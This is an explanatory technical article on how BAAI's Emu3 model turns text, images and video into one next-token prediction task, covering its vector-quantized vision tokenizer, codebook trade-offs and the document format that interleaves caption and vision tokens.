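# How Emu3 turns text, images and video into one next-token prediction problem

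## The separate systems Emu3 was meant to replace

Emu3 is a multimodal AI model that works with text, images and video. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), an independent research institute, released it in autumn 2024. It has 8 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. It treats images and video the way a chatbot treats text, as sequences of symbols from a fixed list, and extends those sequences one symbol at a time. In 2024 most developers used one type of system to make images and video and a quite different type to answer questions about them. BAAI's researchers wanted to show that a single network, of the kind behind chatbots, could do both.

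### Tokens, prediction and the transformer

The symbols are called tokens. In text, a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Suppose the text so far is "She put the kettle on the". A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next: perhaps 0.7 for "stove", 0.1 for "table" and almost nothing for "Tuesday". Software picks a token according to those probabilities, attaches it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. A model that produces its output this way, each item depending on the ones before it, is autoregressive. In symbols, the probability of a whole sequence is a product of next-token probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

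p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training needs no human labels, because existing text already contains the correct next token at every position. When the model gives that token a low probability, the training software adjusts the parameters to raise it. The survey *Next Token Prediction Towards Multimodal Intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that this single objective came to cover many language tasks, both understanding and generation. BAAI hoped it would do the same for pictures.

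The network that makes the predictions is nearly always a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, in proportions that depend on the content, so "bank" has a different vector after "river" than after "savings". The last layer converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

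In an interview published in English as Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, BAAI's chairman used the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* to explain the advance over word vectors from before 2018, which stayed much the same whatever the context. Clues in the novel connect chapters far apart, so following it takes a method that can relate any two tokens in the book. But doubling the length of a sequence roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so relating every pair takes much more computation for a video than for a sentence.

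The tokens in this procedure don't have to be words, but a transformer of this kind needs a sequence of items from a finite list. Text already comes in that form, but pictures vary continuously, so someone must first build a list of visual symbols. Converting a picture into these symbols loses some detail. The most successful image systems of 2024 avoided this by not using such tokens for pictures.

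### One design for making pictures, another for understanding them

Diffusion models dominated image and video generation. To train one, researchers add random noise to real images in varying amounts and teach a network to estimate the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, typically over dozens of steps. Each step refines the whole image, whereas an autoregressive model generates one small region at a time.

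The prompt has to steer this process, and a network that has learned only to remove noise has learned no language. Developers therefore attach a text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into vectors, and feed those vectors into every denoising step. Usually another team trained the encoder earlier, for another purpose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emu3*, BAAI's preprint about the model, list the encoder behind each leading generator. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL use versions of CLIP, an OpenAI network, while the entry for DALL-E 3 is Google's Flan-T5-XXL. Video generators have similar inventories. HunyuanVideo, a generator from the Chinese company Tencent, combines a video encoder-decoder, two text encoders, a time-step encoder and a transformer, according to *Open Video Gen Closes the Gap*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. (A diffusion model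 can use a transformer internally. What sets it apart from a language model is that it removes noise instead of predicting the next token.)

CLIP is also central to the other design, which is used for understanding images. OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder on captioned pictures until each picture's vector was close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To build a vision-language model such as LLaVA, developers take just the image encoder from a model of this kind, add a small layer that converts its output into vectors a language model can accept, and place these alongside the tokens of the user's question. They then train the combined model on images with matching questions and answers. The resulting model can respond to images in text, but it can't generate images.

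Both designs do their own job well. Huang grants that diffusion is excellent for images and video, and that a specialised architecture can work well on a specific problem in one kind of data. The understanding design is also practical, because its developers can start from a language model that has already learned grammar and many facts, and from an encoder that already distinguishes thousands of kinds of object.

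Separate systems become a problem when a product needs to both generate images and answer questions about them. A diffusion generator cannot answer questions about the picture it has just made, and a model like LLaVA cannot alter the picture it has just described. The product can pass a written description from one model to the other, but any detail the description omits, such as the exact position of a shadow, is lost. Training the generator on another hundred million pictures also doesn't improve the system that answers questions.

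Researchers have also criticised each half separately. *Emu* (2023), the paper on BAAI's first multimodal model, objects that most vision-language models freeze the vision encoder and train only on text prediction, so the visual part never improves. *VideoPoet* (2023), a Google paper on video generation, observes that developers mostly extend diffusion models to new tasks by changing the architecture or adding adapter modules. A token-based model can take on a new task just by arranging the sequence differently, and it can reuse the training recipes, software and hardware that engineers spent years optimising for language models.

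Huang himself argues more broadly that a system that needs separate patches and architecture for every kind of data doesn't deserve to be called general intelligence. That describes BAAI's goal, but it may not matter to a developer who only wants good pictures. The argument from shared infrastructure is more concrete because it implies that a unified model should improve with more data and computing power, much as language models did. In early 2024 this was still unproven. Several groups had already tried to build such a model, and none had matched the specialist models at both jobs.

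### Earlier attempts at a single model

The idea of treating pictures as tokens was three years old when BAAI started on Emu3. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov et al., 2021) described OpenAI's first DALL-E, a transformer with 12 billion parameters. A separate network reduced each 256 × 256 image to a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, each chosen from 8,192 possible values. This made the sequence 192 times shorter than a list of raw pixel values, but it blurred some fur and garbled some shop signs. The transformer then learned to continue a caption of up to 256 tokens with the image's 1,024 tokens in a single stream.

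DALL-E already had much of Emu3's scheme, but OpenAI built it almost entirely to make pictures. During training, the team gave image tokens seven-eighths of the weight and text one-eighth, because they mainly wanted to model images. For most of the results they reported, DALL-E produced 512 candidates per caption, and a second network, a contrastive model like CLIP, ranked them to improve quality.

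Diffusion models soon pulled ahead. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) acknowledged by mid-2022 that the new diffusion models produced markedly better-looking images than earlier work. They responded by scaling up Parti, their model at Google, which treats image generation as translation from the prompt's language into one whose words are image tokens. Quality rose steadily as the team enlarged the model from 350 million to 20 billion parameters, and the largest version set a record on a standard benchmark for matching the statistics of real photographs. Parti still wasn't a general model. One half encodes text and the other emits image tokens, so it can't answer a question in words, and a separate network enlarges its 256-pixel output.

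VideoPoet applied the method to video in December 2023. Sequence length quickly becomes a problem with video. Seventeen frames at 896 × 512 pixels, about two seconds, come to 35,840 tokens, which Gu and colleagues judged highly impractical to generate one after another. VideoPoet's language model therefore generated small frames, using 1,280 tokens for a square clip of the same duration, and a second transformer raised the resolution by predicting many tokens in parallel. The team used a frozen T5 encoder for the prompt because they had found that pretrained text representations generally worked better than learning text from scratch. VideoPoet could in principle generate text too, but the team did not test this.

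BAAI's own first attempts kept the specialist parts. Emu, from July 2023, joined a CLIP-type encoder, Meta's language model LLaMA and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. The language model predicted ordinary tokens for text and, for each image, a short series of continuous vectors that Stable Diffusion used as instructions for drawing it. The researchers avoided predicting an image piece by piece in raster order, row after row from the top left. *Emu* calls that approach "counter-intuitive", since pictures are two-dimensional and people don't perceive them as a sequence, and says it had not performed satisfactorily. Little more than a year later, BAAI used that approach in Emu3.

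Emu2 came in between. Sun, Cui and colleagues (2023) scaled it up to 37 billion parameters in *Generative Multimodal Models are In-Context Learners*. They simplified the connection between the encoder and the language model but kept a CLIP-type encoder and a diffusion decoder, now based on SDXL. In pretraining, the language model represented each image with just 64 vectors, so the decoder presumably supplied much of the fine detail in a finished 1024 × 1024 picture. The team then tuned the base model into two versions, Emu2-Chat for conversation and Emu2-Gen for making images.

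The nearest relative of Emu3 is Chameleon, which Meta published in May 2024, when BAAI's project was already under way. Meta turned still images into tokens, mixed them with text tokens and trained one transformer on the result, without using diffusion. Chameleon doesn't handle video. Wang and colleagues also object to its quality. They list its score as 0.39 on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains what the prompt describes, compared with 0.55 for SDXL.

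BAAI had two criticisms of its predecessors. The first was that some of them kept a diffusion model, a separate text encoder or a second refining stage, as their designs show. The second was that the pure token models produced worse results. That claim deserves more caution because it comes from a competitor, but Gu and colleagues, who had every reason to favour the token approach, also wrote in 2023 that language models had not reached the quality of diffusion in tasks such as making video from text.

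### What BAAI released, and when

BAAI began the Emu3 project in February 2024 with about 50 people, led by Xinlong Wang, who had also led the work on Emu2. It released the preprint, *Emu3: Next-Token Prediction is All You Need*, on 27 September and launched the model publicly on 21 October. BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, said that Emu3 "entirely" removed the need for diffusion or for combining separate models, according to a Xinhua report published by China Daily, *Chinese developer launches multimodal model unifying video, image, text* (2024).

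A larger successor, Emu3.5, arrived in October 2025. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Emu3.5* that it has 34.1 billion parameters and that the earlier Emu models had mostly dealt with short or small-scale data. They kept next-token prediction as the training objective but brought back diffusion as an optional way to decode tokens into sharper pictures. *Nature* published the Emu3 work in early 2026. The paper went online in late January, though most accounts date it to February. Huang told his interviewer that it rests on the initial version of Emu3 and on work that BAAI finished in 2024, so the model was more than a year old at publication.

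"Emu3" is the name of a family of models. BAAI's *Emu3* collection on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists four original members:

| Model | Parameters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Emu3-VisionTokenizer | 0.3 billion | converts images and video into tokens, and tokens back into pixels |
| Emu3-Stage1 | 8 billion | pretrained model; captions images and generates them at 512 × 512 |
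| Emu3-Gen | 8 billion | tuned for generation |
| Emu3-Chat | 8 billion | tuned for answering questions about images |

The collection also holds later copies of Gen and Chat with "-hf" added to their names. An early version of BAAI's *Emu3* repository on GitHub offers only the tokenizer, Gen and Chat. The later copy on ecosyste.ms' *Emu3* page records that Stage1 followed in October 2024 and describes Gen and Chat as separately post-trained models. Someone who wants to generate a picture and then discuss it therefore has to load two 8-billion-parameter models, much as with Emu2. Emu3 unifies the architecture, the pretraining and the form of the data, but BAAI trained the tokenizer as a separate network.

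The release is incomplete for video. BAAI calls Stage1 an image pretrained model, which fits the preprint's description of a first training stage without video. The collection contains no pretrained model from the later stage that added video. The sample code for Emu3-Gen produces still images, and the only video example in the repository converts existing frames into tokens and back. In the spring 2025 copy of the repository, BAAI had published fine-tuning scripts but still listed the evaluation code and pretraining scripts among the items to be released.

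## Turning images and video into tokens

Emu3's vision tokenizer is a separate network that converts pixels into tokens and back, using a vocabulary of 32,768 visual tokens. BAAI trained it before the transformer, with methods that have little to do with next-token prediction. The transformer can't learn any visual detail that the tokenizer drops, so the tokenizer's quality limits the whole model.

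### From pixels to codebook entries

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) published the basic design in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. An encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, a codebook lists the allowed vectors, and a decoder turns a grid of them back into an image.

The encoder is a convolutional network. A convolution slides a small window of weights, often 3 × 3, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position, so an edge gives the same response wherever it appears. Emu3's encoder stacks many such layers and reduces the width and height eightfold, so a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid of vectors. Because each layer's window includes neighbouring positions, a vector depends on a wider area than its own 8 × 8 pixels. The areas that tokens represent therefore overlap, and changing one token also alters pixels in the regions around it.

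Quantization comes next. For each vector z from the encoder, the tokenizer finds the closest entry in the codebook e₁, e₂, …, e_K:

k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖

The token is k, the index of the nearest codebook entry. Take a toy codebook with three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and an encoder output of (0.9, 0.2). The squared distances are 0.05, 1.45 and 3.65, so the token is 1. The decoder looks up token 1 and works from (1, 0). An encoder output of (0.8, −0.3) would also have become token 1, so the difference between the two outputs is lost. Emu3's real codebook has 32,768 entries of four numbers each.

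A 512 × 512 image becomes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens. Each token has 32,768 (2¹⁵) possible values and so takes 15 bits, which brings the image to 61,440 bits, or about 7.7 kB. The raw image, with one byte per pixel for each of red, green and blue, takes 786 kB, about a hundred times as much. The transformer benefits mainly from the shorter sequence. It handles 4,096 tokens instead of 786,432 colour values, the same 192-fold reduction as in DALL-E. This cuts the number of comparisons in attention by a factor of nearly 37,000.

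The survey *Compression Tells Intelligence* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats visual tokenizers as related to image formats such as JPEG. Like Emu3's tokenizer, JPEG divides an image into regions, in its case blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and rounds off the pattern in each. It then gives short codes to common symbols and long codes to rare ones, so a clear sky needs fewer bits than a crowd. Emu3's tokenizer uses 15 bits for every region, however detailed it is. In the survey's scheme, the language model corresponds to JPEG's last step, because a good variable-length code depends on the probability of each symbol, which a language model estimates.

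### Training across the quantization step

To train a tokenizer, researchers pass images through it and adjust the encoder, codebook and decoder until the output resembles the input. The images don't need labels. Neural networks learn from gradients, which the training software calculates by working backwards from the output to find how a small change in each number inside the network would affect the loss. Quantization would stop the encoder from improving, because a small change in z nearly always leaves the same codebook entry closest, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is zero.

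Van den Oord and colleagues got round this by copying. The software calculates the gradient for the vector that enters the decoder and applies it unchanged to the vector that left the encoder, as if quantization had not happened. In code this takes one line:

z_q = z + sg[e_k − z]

Here z_q is the decoder's input, and sg means "stop gradient", which tells the software to use the value in the brackets but treat it as a constant when it works backwards. The two z's cancel when the software calculates z_q, so the decoder receives e_k. When the software works backwards, only the first z counts, so the gradient passes straight to the encoder. In the toy example, suppose the gradient shows that a larger second number would improve the picture. The software then moves the encoder's output from (0.9, 0.2) towards (0.9, 0.3) and beyond. Once the second number passes 0.9, (0, 1) becomes the closest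 entry and the token changes. The copied gradient is slightly wrong because it was calculated for e_k, not z. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes such gradients as biased but effective.

The copied gradient bypasses the codebook, so the entries need their own loss. The codebook loss, ‖sg[z] − e_k‖², moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output. Over many images, each entry comes to summarise a cluster of outputs, as the overview *Generative Models* (2026) explains. The commitment loss, β‖z − sg[e_k]‖², moves the encoder's output towards the entry. Without it, the encoder's vectors could keep growing faster than the codebook entries could adjust. Van den Oord's team set β to 0.25 and found that results barely changed for values from 0.1 to 2.0.

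The *Emu3* preprint lists the commitment loss and three others, which evaluate the reconstructed image. The simplest of the three is the L2 loss, which adds up the squared differences between original and reconstructed pixel values. Used alone, it produces blurry images. Suppose the tokens no longer record whether a pixel on the edge of a hair was black (0) or light grey (200), and both are equally likely. Guessing 100 always gives a squared error of 10,000. Guessing 0 or 200 gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 40,000 the other half, for an average of 20,000. The decoder therefore learns to output the grey in between, which blurs the edge.

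Van den Oord's reconstructions were slightly blurry, even with milder compression of about 43-fold. *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) needed stronger compression to make the token sequences short enough for a transformer, and it added the two remaining losses. Emu3's tokenizer descends from the one in that paper, VQGAN.

The perceptual loss passes the original and the reconstruction through a pretrained image-recognition network and compares the network's internal activations. If the decoder shifts every blade of grass by one pixel, the pixel values change a lot but the activations change little, because they respond more to texture than to exact position. Emu3 uses a standard version, LPIPS. The adversarial loss adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish originals from reconstructions. In VQGAN, the discriminator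 classifies each patch of the picture separately. The tokenizer learns to produce reconstructions that the discriminator classifies as originals. The discriminator can easily detect a grey smear where there should be hair, so the decoder learns to draw sharp hairs, even if it puts them in the wrong place.

Developers balance these losses by trial and error. *Vector-quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (2021) reports a search that settled on a weight of 1.0 for L2 and 0.1 each for the perceptual and adversarial losses. The paper also warns that the network used for its perceptual loss was trained on labelled photographs, so information from those labels could leak into the tokens. It therefore leaves out the perceptual loss for any results it reports as unsupervised. This warning bears on BAAI's claims about Emu3, because although the model has no CLIP encoder, its tokenizer learned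 partly from a pretrained vision network.

### What Emu3 added to MoVQGAN

BAAI started from the weights of SBER-MoVQGAN, a 270-million-parameter image tokenizer released by the Russian company Sber. The tokenizer's design comes from *MoVQ* (Zheng, Vuong et al., 2022), which addresses a fault in VQGAN. VQGAN often assigns the same codebook entry to neighbouring patches of skin or sky, so the decoder visibly repeats the same pattern across them.

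In VQGAN the codebook vectors enter only at the start of the decoder. Zheng's team fed them into its later layers too. Such a layer normalises its activations F by subtracting their mean μ and dividing by their standard deviation σ, and then rescales and shifts the result by amounts a and b that it computes from the codebook vector at that position:

F′ = a(z_q) · (F − μ)/σ + b(z_q)

The activations can start from values that differ across the image, such as an encoding of position, so the same entry can produce different textures in different places.

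Tokenizer papers usually report accuracy as PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is 20 · log₁₀(255/RMSE), where RMSE is the root-mean-square error of the pixels on a scale from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, MoVQ reached a PSNR of 22.42, against 19.47 for VQGAN with an equally large codebook. This lowers the typical error from about 27 to 19. However, MoVQ stored four codes at each position and VQGAN only one, so MoVQ used four times as many bits. RQ-VAE is a fairer comparison because it also stored four codes per position, and it had a larger codebook than MoVQ. On portraits, MoVQ scored 26.72 and RQ-VAE 24.53, so MoVQ's decoder probably helps. Emu3 inherits that decoder but stores only one code per position.

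BAAI's main addition was two layers with 3D convolutions in the encoder and two in the decoder, which let the network compress video across time. A 3D convolution covers a patch of several consecutive frames at once, so it can respond to movement. The encoder shrinks a clip fourfold in time and eightfold in both width and height. Four frames at 512 × 512 pixels therefore give 4,096 tokens, as many as one still image of that size. The raw frames take 3.1 MB and the tokens take 7.7 kB, a reduction of about 410 to 1. BAAI then trained the whole network on the image collection LAION-High-Resolution and the video collection InternVid.

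Compression in time works because consecutive frames are mostly alike. One token can describe a patch of motionless wall across four frames as easily as in a single frame. Fast movement is harder to compress because the same 15 bits have to describe several different patches. Even with this compression, one second of video at 24 frames per second takes 24,576 tokens at this resolution, so two seconds already exceed the length that the VideoPoet team had ruled out as impractical.

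### How much detail survives

BAAI tested the tokenizer on 3,172 videos from Pexels, a stock footage site. The researchers encoded and decoded five seconds of each video and compared eight sampled frames with the originals. The table also lists the number of tokens for four square frames and the typical pixel error calculated from PSNR.

| Resolution | Tokens for four frames | PSNR | Typical pixel error (of 255) | SSIM | LPIPS |
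|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 256 | 21.71 | 21 | 0.630 | 0.099 |
| 256 × 256 | 1,024 | 21.59 | 21 | 0.622 | 0.109 |
| 512 × 512 | 4,096 | 22.69 | 19 | 0.690 | 0.112 |
| 720 × 720 | 8,100 | 24.30 | 16 | 0.771 | 0.110 |

SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and identical images score 1. LPIPS is the perceptual distance described above, so lower is better.

At 512 × 512, a pixel's red, green or blue value is typically off by about 19, or 7% of the full range. That is a large error by the standards of photography, but it looks less bad than it sounds. The adversarial loss rewards the decoder for drawing realistic textures, such as grass, even when they don't match the original exactly, which lowers PSNR without bothering most viewers. The LPIPS scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because BAAI trained the tokenizer to reduce the same kind of distance.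 All these figures are for video. A still image doesn't share its 4,096 tokens with other frames, so it is presumably reconstructed more accurately.

Averages like this can hide the failures that people notice first. A face 40 pixels wide and high fills 0.6% of a 512 × 512 frame. If the typical error inside it rose from 19 to 60, enough to ruin the face, the PSNR of the whole frame would fall only from 22.69 to about 22.45.

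Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) built *TokBench* to detect such failures. They collected images containing 17,700 faces and 76,126 words that text-recognition software could read. They then encoded and decoded the images with various tokenizers and ran text-recognition and face-recognition software on the results. A word counts as readable only if the software gets every letter right, including capitalization. BAAI later ran this test at 512 × 512 pixels for its Emu3.5 report, and the older tokenizers did badly. With the tokenizer from Meta's Chameleon, which uses one token for each 16 × 16 pixel region, 31% of large words, under 3% of medium-sized words and 0.6% of small words remained readable. Faces had an average similarity score of 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match.

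The Emu3.5 report gives no TokBench scores for Emu3's own tokenizer. That tokenizer should preserve more detail because its regions are a quarter of the size, but it has the same problem. Wu's team assumes that a letter needs at least 5 × 5 pixels to be clear. At that size, one of Emu3's 8 × 8 regions contains a whole letter and parts of its neighbours, and 15 bits have to encode their shapes, the colour of the ink, the background and the exact position. Nearby tokens carry some of this information, but they also have to encode other letters. An L2 loss alone would blur a word this small. With an adversarial loss, the decoder tends to draw crisp strokes that don't form letters, or a sharp, plausible face that doesn't match anyone in the original image.

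A better transformer cannot recover detail that the tokenizer has discarded. If the tokenizer gives a small 3 and a small 8 the same tokens, a model answering questions about the image receives the same input for both. It can guess a missing letter in "PHARMACY" from context, but not a digit in a phone number. When the model generates an image, the transformer chooses the tokens and the tokenizer's decoder turns them into a picture. If no combination of tokens makes the decoder produce legible small print, no prompt will produce it. The practical remedy is a higher resolution, so that each letter spans more regions, but this lengthens the sequence.

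### Codebook size, sequence length and ease of prediction

A tokenizer's designers can preserve more detail by using more tokens or a larger codebook. More tokens require more computation. If Emu3 used 4 × 4 regions, a 512 × 512 image would take 16,384 tokens and attention would make sixteen times as many comparisons. Larger regions reduce computation, but Esser and colleagues found that reconstructions deteriorated beyond a critical amount of downsampling, which varied with the type of image.

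A larger codebook doesn't lengthen the sequence, but each doubling adds only one bit per token. For Emu3's 8 × 8 regions to store as many bits as 4 × 4 regions would, each token would need 60 bits, which means a codebook of about a billion billion entries. Moderate increases still help. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested several sizes in *Scalable Image Tokenization with Index Backpropagation Quantization*. They measured rFID, which compares the overall statistics of originals and reconstructions and is lower when they match better. The rFID fell from 2.24 with 1,024 entries to 1.37 with 16,384 and 1.00 with 262,144.

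Large codebooks are difficult to train, however. The standard method updates only the chosen entries, so the encoder's outputs drift away from the rest, which then become even less likely to be chosen. Researchers call this codebook collapse. Shi's team reports that VQGAN used 44% of a codebook with 1,024 entries but only 5.9% of one with 16,384. Making the codebook sixteen times as large therefore only about doubled the number of entries in use, from roughly 450 to 970. Using fewer numbers per entry reduces the problem. LlamaGen, another image generator that predicts tokens, used 97% of its entries when each had 8 numbers and 0.29% when each had 256. This may be one reason four numbers per entry suit Emu3.

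Some tokenizers don't use a learned codebook. Finite scalar quantization rounds each number in the encoder's vector to one of a few fixed levels, and every combination of levels counts as an entry. Four numbers with nine levels each give 6,561 entries, and none can drift out of use because they are all fixed. *iFSQ* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a milder imbalance remains because most values fall in the middle levels, and fixes it by reshaping the values before rounding. When diffusion models were trained on the result, image quality was clearly worse than with unrounded vectors at 2 bits per number, comparable at 4 bits, and did not consistently improve beyond that. Emu3 uses 15 bits for four numbers, or 3.75 bits each, which is close to 4, but this may be a coincidence because Emu3 uses a learned codebook.

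The transformer also has to predict whatever the tokenizer records. With 32,768 codebook entries, a uniform guess gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 32,768. A larger codebook lowers that probability and may add entries that hardly differ, such as two nearly identical greys. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability assigned to the correct token, so if that token is one grey, predicting the other is penalized as heavily as predicting a bright red. Some loss of detail is therefore useful. Van den Oord and colleagues saw it as an advantage that their predictor could model the overall structure of an image instead of imperceptible noise.

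Shi's team found that larger codebooks improved both reconstructed and generated images, and that the improvement was greater with a transformer of about a billion parameters than with smaller ones. So the best codebook size probably grows with the size of the model that predicts the tokens.

### Emu3.5's coarser grid

Emu3.5, BAAI's successor to Emu3, fits that pattern. It has about four times as many parameters, and its tokenizer's codebook has four times as many entries.

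| | Emu3 | Emu3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Region per token | 8 × 8 pixels, over four frames in video | 16 × 16 pixels |
| Codebook entries | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Numbers per entry | 4 | 256 |
| Tokenizer parameters | about 0.3 billion | 0.455 billion |
| Tokens for a 512 × 512 image | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Size of those tokens | 7.7 kB | 2.2 kB |

Emu3.5's new tokenizer encodes an image with a quarter of the tokens Emu3's uses and, at 17 bits per token, 28% of the bits. It handles only single frames, so a separate diffusion decoder fills in the motion when Emu3.5 makes continuous video. The larger codebook adds parameters to the transformer, which needs a vector of 5,120 numbers for every entry at its input and another at its output. These vectors account for about 1.3 billion of Emu3.5's 34.1 billion parameters.

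To avoid collapse with such a large codebook and such long vectors, BAAI adopted index backpropagation quantization (IBQ), a method from Shi and colleagues. IBQ scores the encoder's vector against every entry and converts the scores into probabilities. In the forward pass, the decoder receives only the most probable entry. The backward pass uses all the probabilities, so every entry moves a little, in proportion to how well it matched. When Shi's team made only this change to VQGAN with 16,384 entries, codebook usage rose from 5.3% to 98% and rFID fell from 3.98 to 1.67. Updating every entry takes longer, and with 262,144 entries, one pass through the training data took nine hours, compared with four for the old method, which used almost none of the entries.

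*Emu3.5* claims that its tokenizer reconstructs images better than Emu3's despite the shorter sequences, but its comparison table leaves out the Emu3 tokenizer. Part of any gain must come from the training data, to which BAAI added many posters, other images full of text, and faces. On TokBench, 72% of large words, 40% of medium-sized words and 13% of small words stayed readable, compared with 64%, 21% and 4% for the best previous tokenizer in the table. BAAI also claims an advantage on faces, but the average similarity was 0.22, about the same as for several older tokenizers and slightly below the best of them at 0.24. The optional diffusion decoder for still images makes more words readable but doesn't change the average face score. BAAI still considers 1,024 tokens for a 512 × 512 image a limitation.

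To train the Emu3.5 tokenizer, BAAI's researchers also used SigLIP, a pretrained vision encoder similar to CLIP. They added a loss that pulled features inside the tokenizer's decoder towards SigLIP's features for the same image. Because SigLIP was trained on captions, its features reflect what a picture shows as well as its colours and edges. The researchers wanted the tokens to carry some of that meaning, which L2 and adversarial losses do little to encourage. Emu3.5 doesn't need SigLIP after training, so it still runs without a separate vision encoder. But BAAI did use a CLIP-like encoder to train the tokenizer, a year after presenting Emu3 as doing away with CLIP.

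## Writing text, images and video as one sequence

The tokenizer turns a picture into a grid of tokens and a video into a stack of grids, but a language model takes a single sequence. BAAI therefore had to choose where to put the text in that sequence, how to mark where a picture begins and ends, and in what order to read the grid. These choices link text to pictures and video, which other developers do in the network itself, for example by connecting a text encoder to a diffusion model.

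### The document format

BAAI arranged each captioned picture or video as a short document. The *Emu3* preprint gives this layout:

```
[BOS] caption text [SOV] meta text [SOT] vision tokens [EOV] [EOS]
```

The items in brackets are markers. Each is a single token that doesn't occur in ordinary text.

| Item | Content or purpose |
|---|---|
| [BOS] | beginning of the document |
| caption text | a description, in ordinary text tokens |
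| [SOV] | start of the visual part |
| meta text | the size, plus frame rate and duration for video |
| [SOT] | start of the vision tokens |
| vision tokens | the grid, row by row, with [EOL] at row breaks and [EOF] at frame breaks |
| [EOV] | end of the visual part |
| [EOS] | end of the document |

Take an invented picture, 32 pixels wide and 24 high, of a red kite above the sea. The tokenizer divides it into three rows of four regions, and the complete document could be:

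```
[BOS] A red kite above the sea [SOV] 3*4 [SOT]
20417  20417    911  20417  [EOL]
20390  20417   1286  20390  [EOL]
 7342   7345   7342   7342  [EOL]
[EOF] [EOV] [EOS]
```

Here, token 20417 represents a patch of sky, 911 the kite and 1286 its string. If each word of the caption is one token, the document has 30 tokens. The line breaks are only for the reader, since the model receives one continuous sequence.

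Real training pictures are much larger. BAAI rescaled them to an area of about 512 × 512 pixels and kept their proportions, so a square picture has 4,096 vision tokens and 64 row breaks. In the processing code that BAAI (2024) released, a still image also ends with a frame break, as if it were a video with one frame. The code writes each codebook number as a six-digit label, joins the labels into one string and passes it to the text tokenizer, which converts each label into one token.

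### Why the size comes first, in plain text

Without a stated size or row breaks, 4,096 vision tokens could be a square of 64 × 64 regions or a strip of 32 × 128. *Lumina-mGPT* (2024), a paper on another token-based image generator, notes that either one would determine the shape, but argues for using both because a size given before the first vision token helps the model compose the picture, and row breaks show where each token lies in the grid. Row breaks seem to be useful outside next-token prediction too. The diffusion language model in *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) fills in masked tokens instead of working from left to right, but it still uses markers for the ends of rows and frames.

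BAAI wrote each picture's height and width in ordinary digits, whereas Lumina-mGPT has special tokens for them. In the released code, a 512 × 512 picture has the meta text "64*64", its height and width in tokens, and a 720 × 720 picture has "90*90". The preprint gives no reason for using plain text, but plain text has practical advantages. The text tokenizer splits "64*64" into five tokens, one for each digit and one for the asterisk, so the same few tokens can describe any shape. If every shape had its own special token, each of those tokens would need its own training examples. Adding another property, such as frame rate, takes only a few more characters.

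Video needs the frame rate and duration because the grids alone don't determine the playback speed. The same 120 frames could last five seconds at 24 frames per second or ten seconds at 12, and a running dog should move twice as far between frames at the lower rate.

The user can also control a picture's shape through plain text. For a 16:9 picture with the area of a 720 × 720 square, BAAI's code calculates a grid of 68 rows and 120 columns, writes "68*120" after the prompt and adds [SOT]. The model then generates the first vision token.

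### Moving the caption

In the kite document, the caption comes first, so the model learns to predict a picture from a description. For part of the dataset, BAAI moved the caption behind [EOV]:

```
[BOS] [SOV] 3*4 [SOT] ...vision tokens... [EOV] A red kite above the sea [EOS]
```

The model now has to predict the words from the picture. The network and the training objective are the same in both cases. The two orders correspond to two ways of splitting the probability of a caption and an image occurring together:

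p(caption, image) = p(caption) · p(image | caption) = p(image) · p(caption | image)

In principle, a model that has perfectly learned to predict documents with the caption before the image could also describe an image, but it would have to try every possible caption and compare the results. Training it on documents in both orders takes far less computation.

This arrangement also replaces the text encoder of a diffusion generator. The prompt is an earlier part of the sequence, so each vision token can attend to any of its words. When the picture comes first, each word of the description can attend to the whole picture. For questions about a picture, the released code also puts the picture first, followed by the question and then the answer.

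### One vocabulary for words and pictures

Emu3's vocabulary has 184,622 entries, with 151,854 in the text tokenizer and 32,768 in the vision tokenizer's codebook. According to BAAI's *tokenization_emu3.py* (2024), the text tokenizer came from the Qwen language models with 151,643 pieces of text, three control tokens and 205 spare slots. BAAI used four of the spare slots for [BOS], [EOS], [EOL] and [EOF], and added three new entries for [SOV], [SOT] and [EOV].

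The vision tokens come immediately next in the shared vocabulary, so codebook entry 0 is token 151,854 and the kite, entry 911, is token 152,765. The transformer processes these tokens the same way it processes words.

The transformer's input table has a learned row of 4,096 numbers for each vocabulary entry, so the 32,768 vision entries add about 134 million parameters. These rows are separate from the tokenizer's codebook, and the transformer never receives the codebook's four-number vectors. Two entries for nearly the same grey start training with unrelated rows, which become similar only if the entries appear in similar contexts.

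At the other end of the network, a second table converts the final vector h into probabilities. Each entry j has a row wⱼ, and the model computes

p(j) = exp(h · wⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(h · wᵢ)

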